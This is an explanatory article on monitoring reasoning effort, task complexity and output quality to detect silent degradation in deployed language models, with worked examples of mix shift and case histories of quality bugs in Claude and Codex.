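# Monitoring reasoning complexity and output quality to detect silent degradation in deployed AI systems

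## What is silent degradation, and why is a quality score alone not enough to find it?

Silent degradation is a fall in the quality of a deployed AI system's output that triggers no error, outage or existing alarm. For example, a support assistant starts to misstate the refund policy, or a coding agent leaves bugs it would have fixed a month earlier, while every request still returns an answer on time. To catch this, an operator (whoever runs the system for its users) can record how hard the incoming tasks are, how much reasoning the model does on them and how good the answers are, and then compare the three records. This practice is new, and NIST (2026), the US standards agency, noted repeated calls for more guidance in a report on monitoring deployed AI systems that drew on three workshops and a literature review.

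### Outages and silent failures

Queries to a failed database return error codes, and an overloaded server responds more slowly, so operators have long set alarms on errors and response times. Both may stay the same when a language model gets worse, because a worse answer is still fluent text that arrives in the usual way. *Agent Delivery Engineering Predictive Reliability Framework* (2026), a proposal for running software agents dependably, draws this contrast and adds that when several agents pass work along a chain, the odd result can appear far from the agent that went wrong.

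The same framework treats degradation as gradual, with disorder in the system growing exponentially over time. That formula comes from earlier theoretical work. In the best-documented cases, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, traced its own quality problems to particular software changes on particular days, as described in *A postmortem of three recent issues* and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. An operator therefore has to watch for sudden drops as well as gradual decline.

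Engineers of large cloud services encountered silent degradation before it became a problem in language models. *Gray Failure*, a paper on production cloud systems, contrasts gray failure with fail-stop failure, in which a component stops. The key feature of gray failure is what the paper calls differential observability, meaning that applications have problems while the failure detectors may register nothing.

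Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, formally defines silent failure in AI systems. A failure is detectable if at least one of the operator's deployed measures leaves the range it shows when the system is healthy. Otherwise, the operator is blind to the failure. Whether a failure is silent therefore depends on the monitors as much as on the fault. Bajaj calls the blindness "incidental" if an additional monitor could detect the failure but nobody has installed it, and "structural" if no signal available to the operator could reveal it. Of 36 public incidents that Bajaj could verify, 53% were silent. That figure probably does not generalize to all AI failures, because an incident enters the public record only after somebody has noticed it.

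A quality score can also miss degradation. Bajaj cites a case from Pandey's study of agents in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five evaluation periods while output diversity shrank by a factor of 6.5.

### What runs when a model answers

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before answering, many current models write a reasoning trace in which they break the problem down and try out approaches. Agents alternate between reasoning and tool calls, such as running code or searching files. OpenAI, the developer of the GPT models, says reasoning can take from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, depending on the problem. The company hides the text of the trace but returns the token count with each response, so an operator can log how much a model reasoned but can't read the reasoning.

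Developers adjust how much a model reasons with an effort setting. OpenAI's settings range from "none" to "max", though the accepted values and defaults vary by model. According to Anthropic, Claude's equivalent setting applies to all the tokens the model uses, including those in the answer and in tool calls as well as the reasoning trace.

The effort setting does not measure how much reasoning a model did, because recent models from both companies use adaptive reasoning, in which the model decides for each request how long to think. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* describes the setting as soft guidance. At the same setting, a simple factual question may get a direct answer with no reasoning trace, while a tricky debugging task leads to long reasoning. Asking the model in the prompt to think hard also makes reasoning more likely. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, warns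 users of its testing tool Inspect that the setting works as a ceiling for GPT-5.6 models, which may produce no reasoning tokens on easy prompts even at high effort.

A deployed model runs inside a harness, the software that supplies its prompt, tools, memory and settings. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is a harness around a Claude model. The model also depends on serving hardware and the programs that spread it over many chips and route requests to them. Anthropic serves Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Each platform needs its own optimisations, although the company aims for the same quality on all of them. Two people who pick the same model name may therefore be using different harnesses and hardware.

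### Three sources of change

A drop in average quality can come from the model or its serving, the harness, or the traffic. Each cause needs a different fix, usually by a different team.

A deployed model's output can change when the provider updates the model, sends requests to other servers or alters the code that selects tokens. In 2025 Anthropic traced poor answers to a routing error and two faults on its TPU servers, one of them a compiler bug. A firm that rents a model through an API, the interface its software uses to call the model, cannot see these changes or faults directly. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) lists truncated text, fallback to weaker models and aggressive caching as cost-cutting measures that lower correctness without triggering alerts. Some of these happen at the provider and others in the customer's own software.

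The harness can change while the model stays the same. In spring 2026 Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, introduced a bug that discarded earlier reasoning from some sessions, and added an instruction to write more briefly. Users got worse results, but the API was unaffected, so a test that called the model directly would have missed the problem.

The average quality score can fall because users bring harder work, even if nobody has changed the system. A homework assistant gets harder questions in exam season, and a coding tool gets larger programs as more professionals adopt it. A fault in the model can also change the traffic. Users who find that a tool handles hard tasks badly may stop giving it hard tasks, and the average then starts to recover even though the fault remains.

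### Task complexity is not reasoning effort

The phrase "reasoning complexity" covers two quantities. Task complexity is how hard a request is, judged independently of how the monitored model handled it. Reasoning effort is how much work the model does on the request, measured in reasoning tokens, steps or tool calls. OpenAI, for example, says its models use fewer tokens on simpler tasks and reason more on complex ones. Token count measures effort, but because effort and complexity tend to rise together, it is easy to mistake for a measure of difficulty.

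Token counts can mislead as a measure of task difficulty when something other than the task changes the model's effort. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had introduced adaptive reasoning in early February 2026, and that Anthropic lowered the default effort to medium in early March. Anthropic explained that it made the March change because, at high effort, the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. An operator who used token counts to measure difficulty could have wrongly concluded that programmers' problems had become easier.

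The error grows once the operator sorts traffic by that count. Suppose that 20% of requests are hard and normally use many tokens, and that a new default makes the model use few tokens on half of them. The operator's records now show 90% easy requests and 10% hard ones. If the easy requests succeed 95% of the time and the misclassified hard ones 55% of the time, quality in the "easy" group falls from 0.95 to about 0.91. A serious decline on hard tasks is recorded as a small decline on easy ones, while the workload appears to have become easier.

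Rising effort is just as ambiguous, because users may be sending harder requests, or the model may be repeating steps without making progress on the same requests as before. An operator with a separate measure of task complexity can remove much of this ambiguity by comparing effort on equally difficult tasks, but such a measure is hard to get from live traffic.

### The arithmetic of an average

Sort the requests into levels of task complexity. Write $w_k$ for the share of traffic at level $k$ and $q_k$ for the average quality at that level. Average quality is then

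$$Q = \sum_k w_k \, q_k$$

or, in words, the sum over complexity levels of traffic share times quality at that level. This is an identity, true by the definition of an average however one draws the levels. The shares describe what users ask for and the $q_k$ describe how well the system copes, and a single score $Q$ mixes the two.

In a simple example, 80% of tasks are easy and 20% are hard, and quality is the fraction of tasks done correctly. Quality starts at 0.95 on easy tasks and 0.70 on hard ones, so the average is 0.76 + 0.14 = 0.90. Then a fault lowers quality on hard tasks to 0.55 while the share of easy tasks rises to 87.5%. The new average is 0.875 × 0.95 + 0.125 × 0.55, which is still 0.90, even though the failure rate on hard tasks has risen from 30% to 45%.

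Fixed-mix quality corrects for this by recalculating the average with the old shares and the new quality levels. Here it is 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.55 = 0.87, three points below the starting average.

If the system stays the same but hard tasks rise to 40% of traffic, the average drops to 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.85. Fixed-mix quality stays at 0.90, but an alarm on the average sends engineers looking for a fault that does not exist.

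| Case | Easy share | Easy quality | Hard share | Hard quality | Average quality | Fixed-mix quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80% | 0.95 | 20% | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Worse system, easier traffic | 87.5% | 0.95 | 12.5% | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Same system, harder traffic | 60% | 0.95 | 40% | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

Both cases are instances of Simpson's paradox, in which an association between two variables emerges, disappears or reverses when the population is divided into groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) gives an example from early Covid-19 data, in which the fatality rate was higher in Italy than in China overall, yet higher in China within every age group. In the monitoring examples, the two variables are the period (before or after) and success, and the groups are the complexity levels. The unchanged system with harder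 traffic fits a variety named after the statistician George U. Yule, in which the variables are associated in the total but not within any group. The cause is also called mix shift. According to the encyclopedia, such reversals cannot occur if the grouping is uncorrelated with the variable under comparison, which here means that both periods have the same share of hard tasks. Fixed-mix quality meets this condition because it is calculated with the same mix of complexity levels for both periods.

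Public health statisticians have used the same calculation, called direct standardization, since the 1840s. Curtin and Klein's *Direct Standardization (Age-Adjusted Death Rates)*, a guide from the US National Center for Health Statistics, illustrates it with two invented communities. Community A has lower death rates than community B at every age, but 60% of its people are 65 or older, so its overall rate is higher, at 50 deaths per 1,000 compared with 40 in B. The rates become 42 in A and 52 in B when both are recalculated for the same age distribution.

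Curtin and Klein's cautions also apply to AI systems. An adjusted rate is useful only for comparison, and both rates being compared must use the same reference population. The fall in the worked example is 3 points with the 80/20 mix but would be 7.5 points with an even split, so an operator who updates the reference mix every month cannot compare one month with the next. Curtin and Klein also advise against standardizing when the groups move in opposite directions. Suppose quality on easy tasks rises to 0.98 while quality on hard tasks falls to 0.58. Fixed-mix quality is then 0.784 + 0.116 = 0.90, which again hides the drop on hard tasks. They recommend looking at the individual groups instead. For an AI system, that means charting quality separately for each important slice. A slice is any subset of traffic analysed on its own, such as hard coding tasks served on one type of hardware.

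Fixed-mix quality also has no term for kinds of task that the baseline never contained, since there is no earlier quality to compare them with. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) treats such inputs separately. It splits a drop in a model's performance into parts due to more frequent hard examples, changed results on the same kinds of input, and inputs that were rare or absent before. In one test case, a model trained on census data from West Virginia predicted employment correctly 70% of the time there and 61% of the time in Maryland. To separate the parts, the method trains a classifier to tell the two populations apart and gives the most weight to examples that the classifier cannot confidently place in either. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) points out that economists make a similar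 split with the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition. Tasks within a difficulty level can also change. If this month's "hard" tasks are harder than last month's, quality at that level falls without any fault in the system.

Even with good levels, fixed-mix quality can only distinguish a change in traffic from other causes. It cannot show whether the fault lies in the model, its serving or the harness. A record of reasoning effort helps narrow this down. If quality and effort on hard tasks fall together, the effort setting and the prompt are natural places to look first. If effort holds steady while quality falls, a fault elsewhere, such as in token selection, becomes more plausible. Effort cannot replace the quality score, though. In Anthropic's internal tests, medium effort did only slightly worse than high on most tasks and took much less time, so a fall in token counts can save time with little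 loss of quality.

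## How have AI systems got worse without setting off an alarm?

In 2023 many users complained that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, had got worse. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou tested the complaint from outside the company in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023) by putting the same questions to the March and June versions of the model. GPT-4 correctly answered whether a number was prime 97.6% of the time in March and 2.4% of the time in June. According to betterthangood's *Yes, the models got dumber*, the model also stopped explaining its refusals of sensitive questions and gave a one-line apology instead.

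The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that every number in the test was prime, so a model that couldn't recognise primes would get full marks if it always answered "prime" and none if it always answered "not prime". They argued that GPT-4's behaviour had changed, but that the test couldn't show a loss of ability. When Chen and colleagues added an equal number of non-primes, accuracy still fell from 84% to 51%, about what guessing would give. Their coding test had a similar weakness. The share of answers that ran as code dropped from 52% to 10%, largely because the June model had started putting formatting marks around its code. The code itself may have been no worse, but customers' software that ran the answers directly would still have broken.

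Chen and colleagues could see only the models' answers, but a provider can also inspect its servers, its code and the dates of its changes. Anthropic and OpenAI have since published their findings from such inspections.

### Misrouted requests and missing tokens

Claude users began reporting poor answers in early August 2025. At first, Anthropic could not tell these reports from the usual complaints. It opened an investigation in late August, after the reports became more frequent and persistent, and found three overlapping bugs in the systems that serve the model.

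The earliest was a routing error. On August 5, Anthropic began sending some short requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers it was preparing for a context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of one million tokens. Anthropic puts the initial share at 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, sent many more short requests to those servers. The share peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. Anthropic does not explain why these servers gave worse answers to short requests.

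A fault of this size barely changes an average. If requests normally succeed 90% of the time and misrouted ones succeed 70% of the time, misrouting 0.8% of requests lowers the overall success rate by 0.16 percentage points. Even misrouting 16% lowers it by only 3.2 points.

Individual users could fare much worse than the average because Anthropic's routing is "sticky", meaning that follow-up requests tend to go to the server that answered the first one. If 0.8% of requests were misrouted and each request were routed independently, about a third of 50-request conversations would contain a misrouted request, and most of those would contain only one. If each conversation instead stayed on one server, the same average would mean that 0.8% of conversations were misrouted from beginning to end and the rest were unaffected. In practice, about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go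 to the wrong type of server, and some had much more trouble than others. Users could therefore disagree about whether Claude was working properly.

Misrouting was less common when customers used Claude through other companies' clouds. It peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% of requests on Google Cloud's Vertex AI.

The second bug began on August 25, when Anthropic misconfigured its TPU servers. A speed optimisation then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely fit the context. A user who asked a question in English might see a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, or an obvious syntax error in code. The bug affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2, when Anthropic reversed the change.

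The third bug involved the compiler, the program that translates Anthropic's code into instructions for the TPU chips. To choose the next token, Claude calculates a probability for each candidate. It keeps just enough of the most probable candidates for their combined probability to reach a threshold such as 0.99, then draws one of them at random. The models run across tens of chips, so the chips must exchange data to find the most probable candidates.

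In December 2024 Anthropic noticed that its TPU code sometimes dropped the most probable token when temperature, the setting for randomness, was zero. Engineers added a workaround and later traced the problem to rounding. The models calculate probabilities in a 16-bit number format, but the compiler converted some steps to 32 bits for speed. In that 16-bit format 0.4312 and 0.4308 round to the same number, while in 32 bits they remain different. Steps running at different precision could therefore rank different tokens first, and the code sometimes excluded the most probable token from the candidates.

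In late August 2025 (Anthropic's account gives both August 25 and August 26), engineers rewrote this code to fix the rounding problem and removed the workaround, which now seemed unnecessary but had been hiding a worse bug. The TPU code found the top candidates with a fast, approximate method that sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together). The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. The bug could also appear or disappear depending on whether debugging tools were on, which made it very hard to study.

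Anthropic confirmed this bug in Claude Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change there on September 4. It reversed the change on Opus 3 on September 12 after noticing user reports consistent with the bug. It could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there too as a precaution. The company then switched to an exact method of ranking tokens, which was slightly slower. It has not published what share of traffic the corrupted tokens or the compiler bug affected, so nobody outside the company can say how much damage they did compared with the misrouting.

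Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, had engineers try out changes by hand, and released changes to a small "canary" group first. These checks missed the damage partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. If a coding agent writes a syntax error, reads the error message and corrects the line, the finished program still passes its test, and the pass rate doesn't include the extra steps the repair took. Anthropic also admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Its privacy rules made the damage harder to detect because they limit engineers' access to conversations that users have not submitted as feedback.

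Tests also have to run on the live system to catch misrouted requests, which occur only there. After the incident, Anthropic promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production servers. Negative reports had spiked on August 29, the day of the load-balancing change, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect the two because the change looked so ordinary.

The public learned of this in stages. *Model output quality* (2025), an incident log on Anthropic's status page, described two of the bugs on September 9, five weeks after the misrouting began. It omitted the corrupted tokens, which Anthropic had already dealt with, and listed the routing error as resolved. By Anthropic's later account, the fix did not reach all of the company's own platforms and Vertex AI until September 16, and was still being rolled out to Bedrock when the full report came out on September 17. A customer who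 believed the log could have searched their own software for the cause of continuing bad answers.

### Many small causes in Codex

OpenAI had a similar experience with its coding agent, Codex. It launched a new model for the agent, GPT-5-Codex, on September 15, 2025, and over the following weeks a growing number of users said publicly that Codex was performing worse. OpenAI's staff saw no immediate sign of this in their own use or in the main product metrics, but the company still assigned a group of engineers to investigate full time for a week. In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, Tibo and the Codex team (2025) reported that the engineers had found several smaller problems, but no single large fault that would explain a steady decline.

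The team expanded the program's feedback command so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the piece of hardware that had served it, and was soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day. It moved every OpenAI employee onto the same setup as the public. It also removed more than 60 feature flags, which turn parts of a program on for some users and off for others, because each flag multiplied the number of versions people might be using.

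To look for faults that no single complaint would expose, OpenAI's engineers trained statistical models to predict hourly user retention, meaning whether people kept using Codex. The inputs included the hardware, the program version, the time of day and the user's subscription. Retention is an indirect measure of quality, because people stop using a program for many reasons. Evaluations on each type of hardware showed slightly worse performance on some older machines, and the retention results gave this finding some support. OpenAI took those machines out of service.

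Another cause was compaction. When a session nearly fills the context window, Codex has the model summarise the conversation, clears the window and continues from the summary. Very long sessions are compacted repeatedly, so the model works from summaries of summaries and can't recover details that an early summary left out. Evaluations confirmed that performance got worse as the number of compactions in a session rose. More sessions also used compaction over time. OpenAI's changelog lists automatic compaction as a new feature in the September 2025 entry that introduced GPT-5-Codex, so users who dated the decline to the new model may partly have been noticing this change to the harness.

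The team also found a bug in constrained sampling, which limits the tokens a model may choose so that its output follows a required format. The bug pushed the model into token sequences unlike those in its training data, and the model sometimes switched languages mid-sentence. In Tibo's example, an English explanation of some code ends in Korean. OpenAI estimated that the bug affected under 0.25% of sessions. To a user, the result would have looked much like Anthropic's corrupted tokens a few weeks earlier, though the cause was different.

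Users were also connecting Codex to more external tools, while OpenAI's evaluations favoured simpler setups. Monitoring session length would not have revealed this change, since the numbers of turns and tokens per session had held fairly steady for weeks.

Engineers spent much of the week ruling out possible causes. They reviewed over 100 code changes to the interface between Codex and the model, and compared the exact tokens sent through it over several months. They found two extra newline characters around the description of the tools, which they judged harmless. Evaluations of web search and of two months of prompt changes showed no decline. When the engineers tested successive versions of the Codex program, version 0.45 performed as well as earlier ones while using about 10% fewer tokens, so treating a drop in tokens as a sign of trouble would have caused a false alarm.

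Tibo gives no figures for how much the old hardware or the repeated summaries lowered quality. The account makes a good case that these problems were real, but it can't establish that together they explain the complaints.

### A bug the investigation did not find

At least one fault was live throughout that week and went undetected. A developer who goes by johnzfitch traced it and described it in *Ghost in the Codex Machine*. At the end of September 2025, OpenAI had added a security measure called process hardening to the Codex program. It ran before the main program started and deleted environment variables that tell the operating system where to find shared code libraries. Any program that Codex then launched started without them.

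On most computers this made no difference. On machines with specialised libraries in unusual places, such as those used for scientific computing or GPU work, the launched program could not find its fast mathematical library and used a slow one, or ran on the main processor instead of the GPU, usually without an error message. In johnzfitch's test, a calculation that took 0.24 seconds with the variables in place took 2.7 seconds without them, about 11 times as long. For GPU work, johnzfitch puts the slowdown at 100 to 300 times but gives no timings.

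The first affected version, 0.43.0, came out on October 1. johnzfitch reported the cause on January 8, 2026, and OpenAI merged a fix the next day. OpenAI confirms in the release notes for version 0.80.0 that the missing variables had slowed some work by a factor of ten or more, and thanks johnzfitch for the investigation. According to the note attached to the fix, OpenAI had introduced the measure as a sensible precaution, not in response to any known security problem.

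OpenAI does not link this bug to the previous autumn's complaints in either place. The bug may have contributed to them. Tibo's team had noticed the model retrying tasks with longer and longer time limits, as one would expect if the programs it launched had become ten times slower. But the bug could have affected only a minority of users, and it can't explain any complaint made before October 1.

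OpenAI had evaluated every version of the program from 0.40 onwards, including the affected ones, and found no decline, probably because its test machines did not depend on the deleted variables. The fault appeared only when an affected version ran on certain users' computers, so testing the right versions was not enough to detect it.

### Three changes to Claude Code

Anthropic's second investigation, published in April 2026, dealt with the three harness changes behind that spring's complaints about Claude Code.

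Anthropic made the first change on March 4, lowering the default effort to shorten waits, and told users about it in the program. People soon began reporting that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting more visible with a startup notice and an on-screen selector, but most users kept the medium default. Anthropic restored high effort as the default on April 7.

A second change followed on March 26. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that on each new turn the model can refer back to why it made an edit or used a tool. To save time and money, Anthropic also caches recently processed text. After a period of inactivity the cached text expires, and the system must process the whole conversation again when the next message arrives, which can be expensive. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*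 reports an extreme example from Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, in which a user returns after an hour to a conversation of 900,000 tokens.

Anthropic wanted to reduce this cost by deleting old reasoning once, when a user came back after more than an hour away. Because of a bug, the program kept deleting it at every turn for the rest of the session, leaving only the latest block. If the user sent a message while the model was partway through using a tool, the program deleted even the reasoning from the current task. The model kept working, but with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users noticed that it was forgetful, repeated itself and picked odd tools.

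The same bug also made each call cost more, because the text of the conversation kept changing and no longer matched the cached copy. Anthropic believes this explains separate complaints that users were reaching their usage limits sooner than expected. The complaints about quality and about usage limits probably had the same cause.

The faulty code had passed human and automated review, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It took effect only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, so short tests didn't trigger it. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to find. One was running only inside the company, and the other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most sessions. Engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and released a fix on April 10. Anthropic later ran its automated reviewer on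 the faulty code again, this time supplying the relevant code repositories. The reviewer found the bug when it ran on the newer Claude Opus 4.7 but missed it when it ran on Opus 4.6.

Anthropic made the third change on April 16, when it launched Opus 4.7. Because that model tends to be wordy, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt, the text that the harness gives the model before the user's first message. The instruction limited the model to 25 words between tool calls, and to 100 words in a final answer unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20.

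That 3% is weak evidence on its own. Anthropic does not name the evaluation, say how much its score normally varies or explain why shorter messages should produce worse code. InfoQ quotes a user who thinks that a model told not to describe its checks will skip them. The same user believed the instruction was still in the prompt after Anthropic reported removing it, and wrote a workaround that seemed to help. InfoQ takes the workaround's success as confirmation of Anthropic's diagnosis, but one person's experience without a controlled comparison is weak support for it.

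The timing of the three changes helps explain why the complaints were so inconsistent. From March 26 to April 7, the lower effort and the deleted reasoning were both in force, so a user could run into either or both. None of the three changes was in force from April 10 to April 16, after which the length limit began. Someone who gave up on Claude Code in late March and someone who first tried it on April 12 would have given different but accurate accounts of it.

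Some users doubted Anthropic's account of its motives, including a commenter quoted by InfoQ who suspected that the company had deleted old reasoning mainly to save money and was using faster responses as an excuse. Others said that Claude Code was handing tasks to the smaller Haiku model more often than they expected, and that only the detailed logs revealed it. Anthropic's report does not cover this problem. Stella Laurenzo, a customer, had analysed thousands of session logs and found symptoms similar to those Anthropic described.

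### Codex again in 2026

Codex had more trouble in 2026, but OpenAI published much less about it. Editor J reports in the blog post *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7* that the head of Codex announced in mid-May that his team had fixed two issues that could explain about 48 hours of worse performance from GPT-5.5. OpenAI did not say what the issues were or publish a postmortem.

In a more detailed announcement on September 12, after complaints about the GPT-6 Astra model in Codex, Tibo listed several repairs, according to Sina's Chinese-language report *OpenAI Codex产品负责人：已修复Astra多项质量问题，今日午夜前将重置* (2026). One problem was with skills, which are written instructions that the model loads for particular kinds of task. Some skills written for earlier models loaded too often with Astra or prevented it from checking its own work. These faults could appear without anyone editing a skill, because OpenAI had replaced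 the model the skills were written for. OpenAI's *Rethinking skills and prompts for GPT-6 Astra* advises customers to revisit skill descriptions and prompts to avoid filling the context with unnecessary text.

Tibo's team also switched off an optional experiment in managing context. It could make the model stop too early or reply to an old message, and had affected 4,000 to 5,000 users by a rough estimate. Long sessions were evidently still a weak point nearly a year after the first investigation. At launch, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* had introduced a new way for Codex to preserve and retrieve context when the window fills. Earlier models had relied on compaction. Tibo did not say whether the experiment involved the new method.

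Finally, the team removed some misconfigured engines, the programs that run the model on OpenAI's servers. Quality was measurably lower for the small share of traffic they handled. Sina does not say how large that share was or when the problem started, so readers cannot tell how long users had been getting worse answers.

### From first fault to repair

For the better-documented faults the dates are available. The table counts the days from the first affected release or request to the first fix.

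| Fault | Start | First fix | Days | Who or what it affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude requests sent to wrong servers | Aug 5, 2025 | Sep 4, 2025 | 30 | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, 16% in the worst hour |
| Corrupted tokens in Claude | Aug 25, 2025 | Sep 2, 2025 | 8 | Share not published |
| Compiler bug in Claude Haiku 3.5 | Aug 25 or 26, 2025 | Sep 4, 2025 | 9 or 10 | Share not published |
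| Codex deleting library settings | Oct 1, 2025 | Jan 9, 2026 | 100 | Users with specialised libraries |
| Lower default effort in Claude Code | Mar 4, 2026 | Apr 7, 2026 | 34 | Users who kept the default |
| Claude Code deleting earlier reasoning | Mar 26, 2026 | Apr 10, 2026 | 15 | Sessions idle for over an hour |
| Length limit in Claude Code | Apr 16, 2026 | Apr 20, 2026 | 4 | Share not published |

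These periods are longer than the detection delay, which ends at the first justified alarm, and the gap varies widely. Users objected to the lower effort setting soon after it appeared, and Anthropic knew exactly what it had changed, so it spent most of those 34 days deciding whether the complaints outweighed the shorter waits. With the deleted library settings, nearly all of the 100 days passed before anyone told OpenAI the cause, and it merged a fix within a day of receiving johnzfitch's explanation.

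The length limit lasted only four days, but Anthropic was already investigating Claude Code when it added the limit to the prompt. The company's routine tests had run for weeks without finding a problem. If it had not been examining the prompt piece by piece to explain earlier complaints, the limit could easily have stayed in place much longer.

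## How can task complexity and reasoning effort be measured in live traffic?

In OpenAI's 2025 investigation of Codex, session length did not show that users were connecting more external tools. To detect such a change in the work, an operator has to measure task complexity from the requests themselves. This is harder than measuring effort, because most systems already count tokens and tool calls, but live requests have no difficulty labels.

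Live requests have no complexity labels, so an operator can have a model or simple program score each request from only what the user provided before the work begins. Reasoning effort can be counted directly, but the counts are easy to misread.

### Scoring a request before the answer exists

The simplest way to estimate a request's difficulty is to ask a language model to rate it from 1 to 10. To check the ratings, the operator needs tasks of known difficulty. *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (2026) takes them from ENEM, Brazil's national exam for school leavers, whose past questions have difficulty values derived from students' answers. It compares ten models and eight prompt styles. One prompt gives a minimal instruction, another adds two questions with their correct ratings, and a third has the model consider reading level, background knowledge, reasoning steps and the quality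 of the wrong options before rating the question.

The study measures how far the ratings are from the true difficulty and whether they rank the questions correctly. Ranking matters more for monitoring. If a model rates every task two points too high, the operator can move the boundary between easy and hard with almost no loss, but moving the boundary can't fix ratings that rank hard tasks below easy ones. Exam questions are also easier to rate than many live requests, because each contains everything needed to judge its difficulty. A request to "fix the failing test" could need a one-character change or a week's work, and a model can't tell which without seeing the code.

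Measuring task complexity in estimated human time gives the score a unit that people can check. For *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) had Claude estimate how long a person without AI would need to do the work in each of a million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The estimates averaged 3.1 hours overall, 3.3 hours for software development requests, and 1.8 hours for help with everyday personal tasks. Claude also estimated how many years of education a reader would need to understand the user's prompts, which came to 13.8 for software and 9.1 for personal tasks.

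Appel and colleagues checked the new measures by comparing Claude's ratings with a researcher's ratings of a small set of conversations that users had submitted as feedback. The education estimates also rose with workers' actual education levels across occupations. Appel and colleagues describe the measures as directionally accurate, so a higher score usually goes with a more complex task, but the exact score may be wrong.

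METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, used a model to estimate how long coding work would take a person. It collected 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its staff had produced in January 2026, shortened them with one model, and had GPT-5 estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed. GPT-5's estimates had a correlation of 0.83, on a logarithmic scale, with 34 estimates by METR staff. They were usually within a factor of two or three of the staff estimates, and were more often too high than too low.

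In an earlier Anthropic test on software tickets, people's estimates had a correlation of 0.67 with the time the work actually took, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's had a correlation of at most 0.48. METR used different tasks and compared GPT-5's estimates with other estimates rather than actual times, so the two sets of results don't show that GPT-5 estimates better than people.

Even an error of two or three times cancels out when the operator compares one month with the next, provided the bias is constant. Errors that vary from task to task do more harm, because they put tasks in the wrong level. In the earlier example, quality on hard tasks falls from 0.70 to 0.55 while quality on easy tasks stays at 0.95. If a quarter of the tasks labelled hard are really easy, measured quality in that group falls from about 0.76 to 0.65, so the operator records a drop of 11 points instead of 15.

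Appel and colleagues and METR both based their time estimates on whole transcripts. An operator can instead ask a model to estimate time from the request alone, but will have to validate those estimates separately, because the published checks were done on estimates made with access to the answer.

Some estimators of task complexity don't need a model. Before the work starts, a program can count the words the user sent, the files attached or the tools connected. These counts are exact and take little compute, and the operator can validate them by checking whether success falls as they rise on tasks with known outcomes. They fail when a task's size doesn't match its difficulty, as with an easy search for a date in a 300-page contract or a one-line mathematical problem that may be too hard for the model.

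Context length also depends partly on the harness, as the deleted reasoning in Claude Code and the compaction in Codex showed. To measure the request, an operator should therefore count only what the user supplied, not the system prompt, earlier reasoning or tool results. Likewise, the number of tools available can help describe a task, but the number of tools the model calls measures effort.

### Difficulty from many models' answers

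Item response theory, which exam boards use to compare questions and candidates, works backwards from results. Its simplest version has one parameter per question and takes its name from the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. *What Makes Something Hard(er)?* (2026) applies it to language models, treating each model as a candidate. If model $i$ has ability $\theta_i$ and question $j$ has difficulty $b_j$, the probability of a correct answer is

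$$P(R_{ij}=1)=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-(\theta_i-b_j))}$$

where $R_{ij}$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Only the gap between ability and difficulty matters. When they are equal the model has a 50% chance, and an advantage of one unit raises this to 73%.

Suppose five models, all with ability 0, attempt two questions. Four solve question A and one solves question B. The difficulties that best fit these results are −1.39 for A and +1.39 for B, because the formula then gives success rates of 80% and 20%. Real models differ in ability, so the software estimates abilities and difficulties together by finding the values that make the observed right and wrong answers most likely.

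The formula also shows where a loss of ability would be visible. The table gives the success rates for a model whose ability falls from 2 to 1.

| Task difficulty | Success at ability 2 | Success at ability 1 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 98% | 95% | 3 points |
| 0 | 88% | 73% | 15 points |
| 2 | 50% | 27% | 23 points |
| 6 | 2% | 1% | 1 point |

The same loss is barely detectable on tasks that are very easy or far too hard for the model, so an operator who wants to notice it needs to accurately label tasks of intermediate difficulty.

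*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) checks fitted difficulties against how well several language models answer the questions without being shown examples, and against older measures, such as the number of reasoning steps in a mathematics problem or the school grade of a science question. An operator can run a similar check by testing whether the success rate of models left out of the fit falls steadily as difficulty rises.

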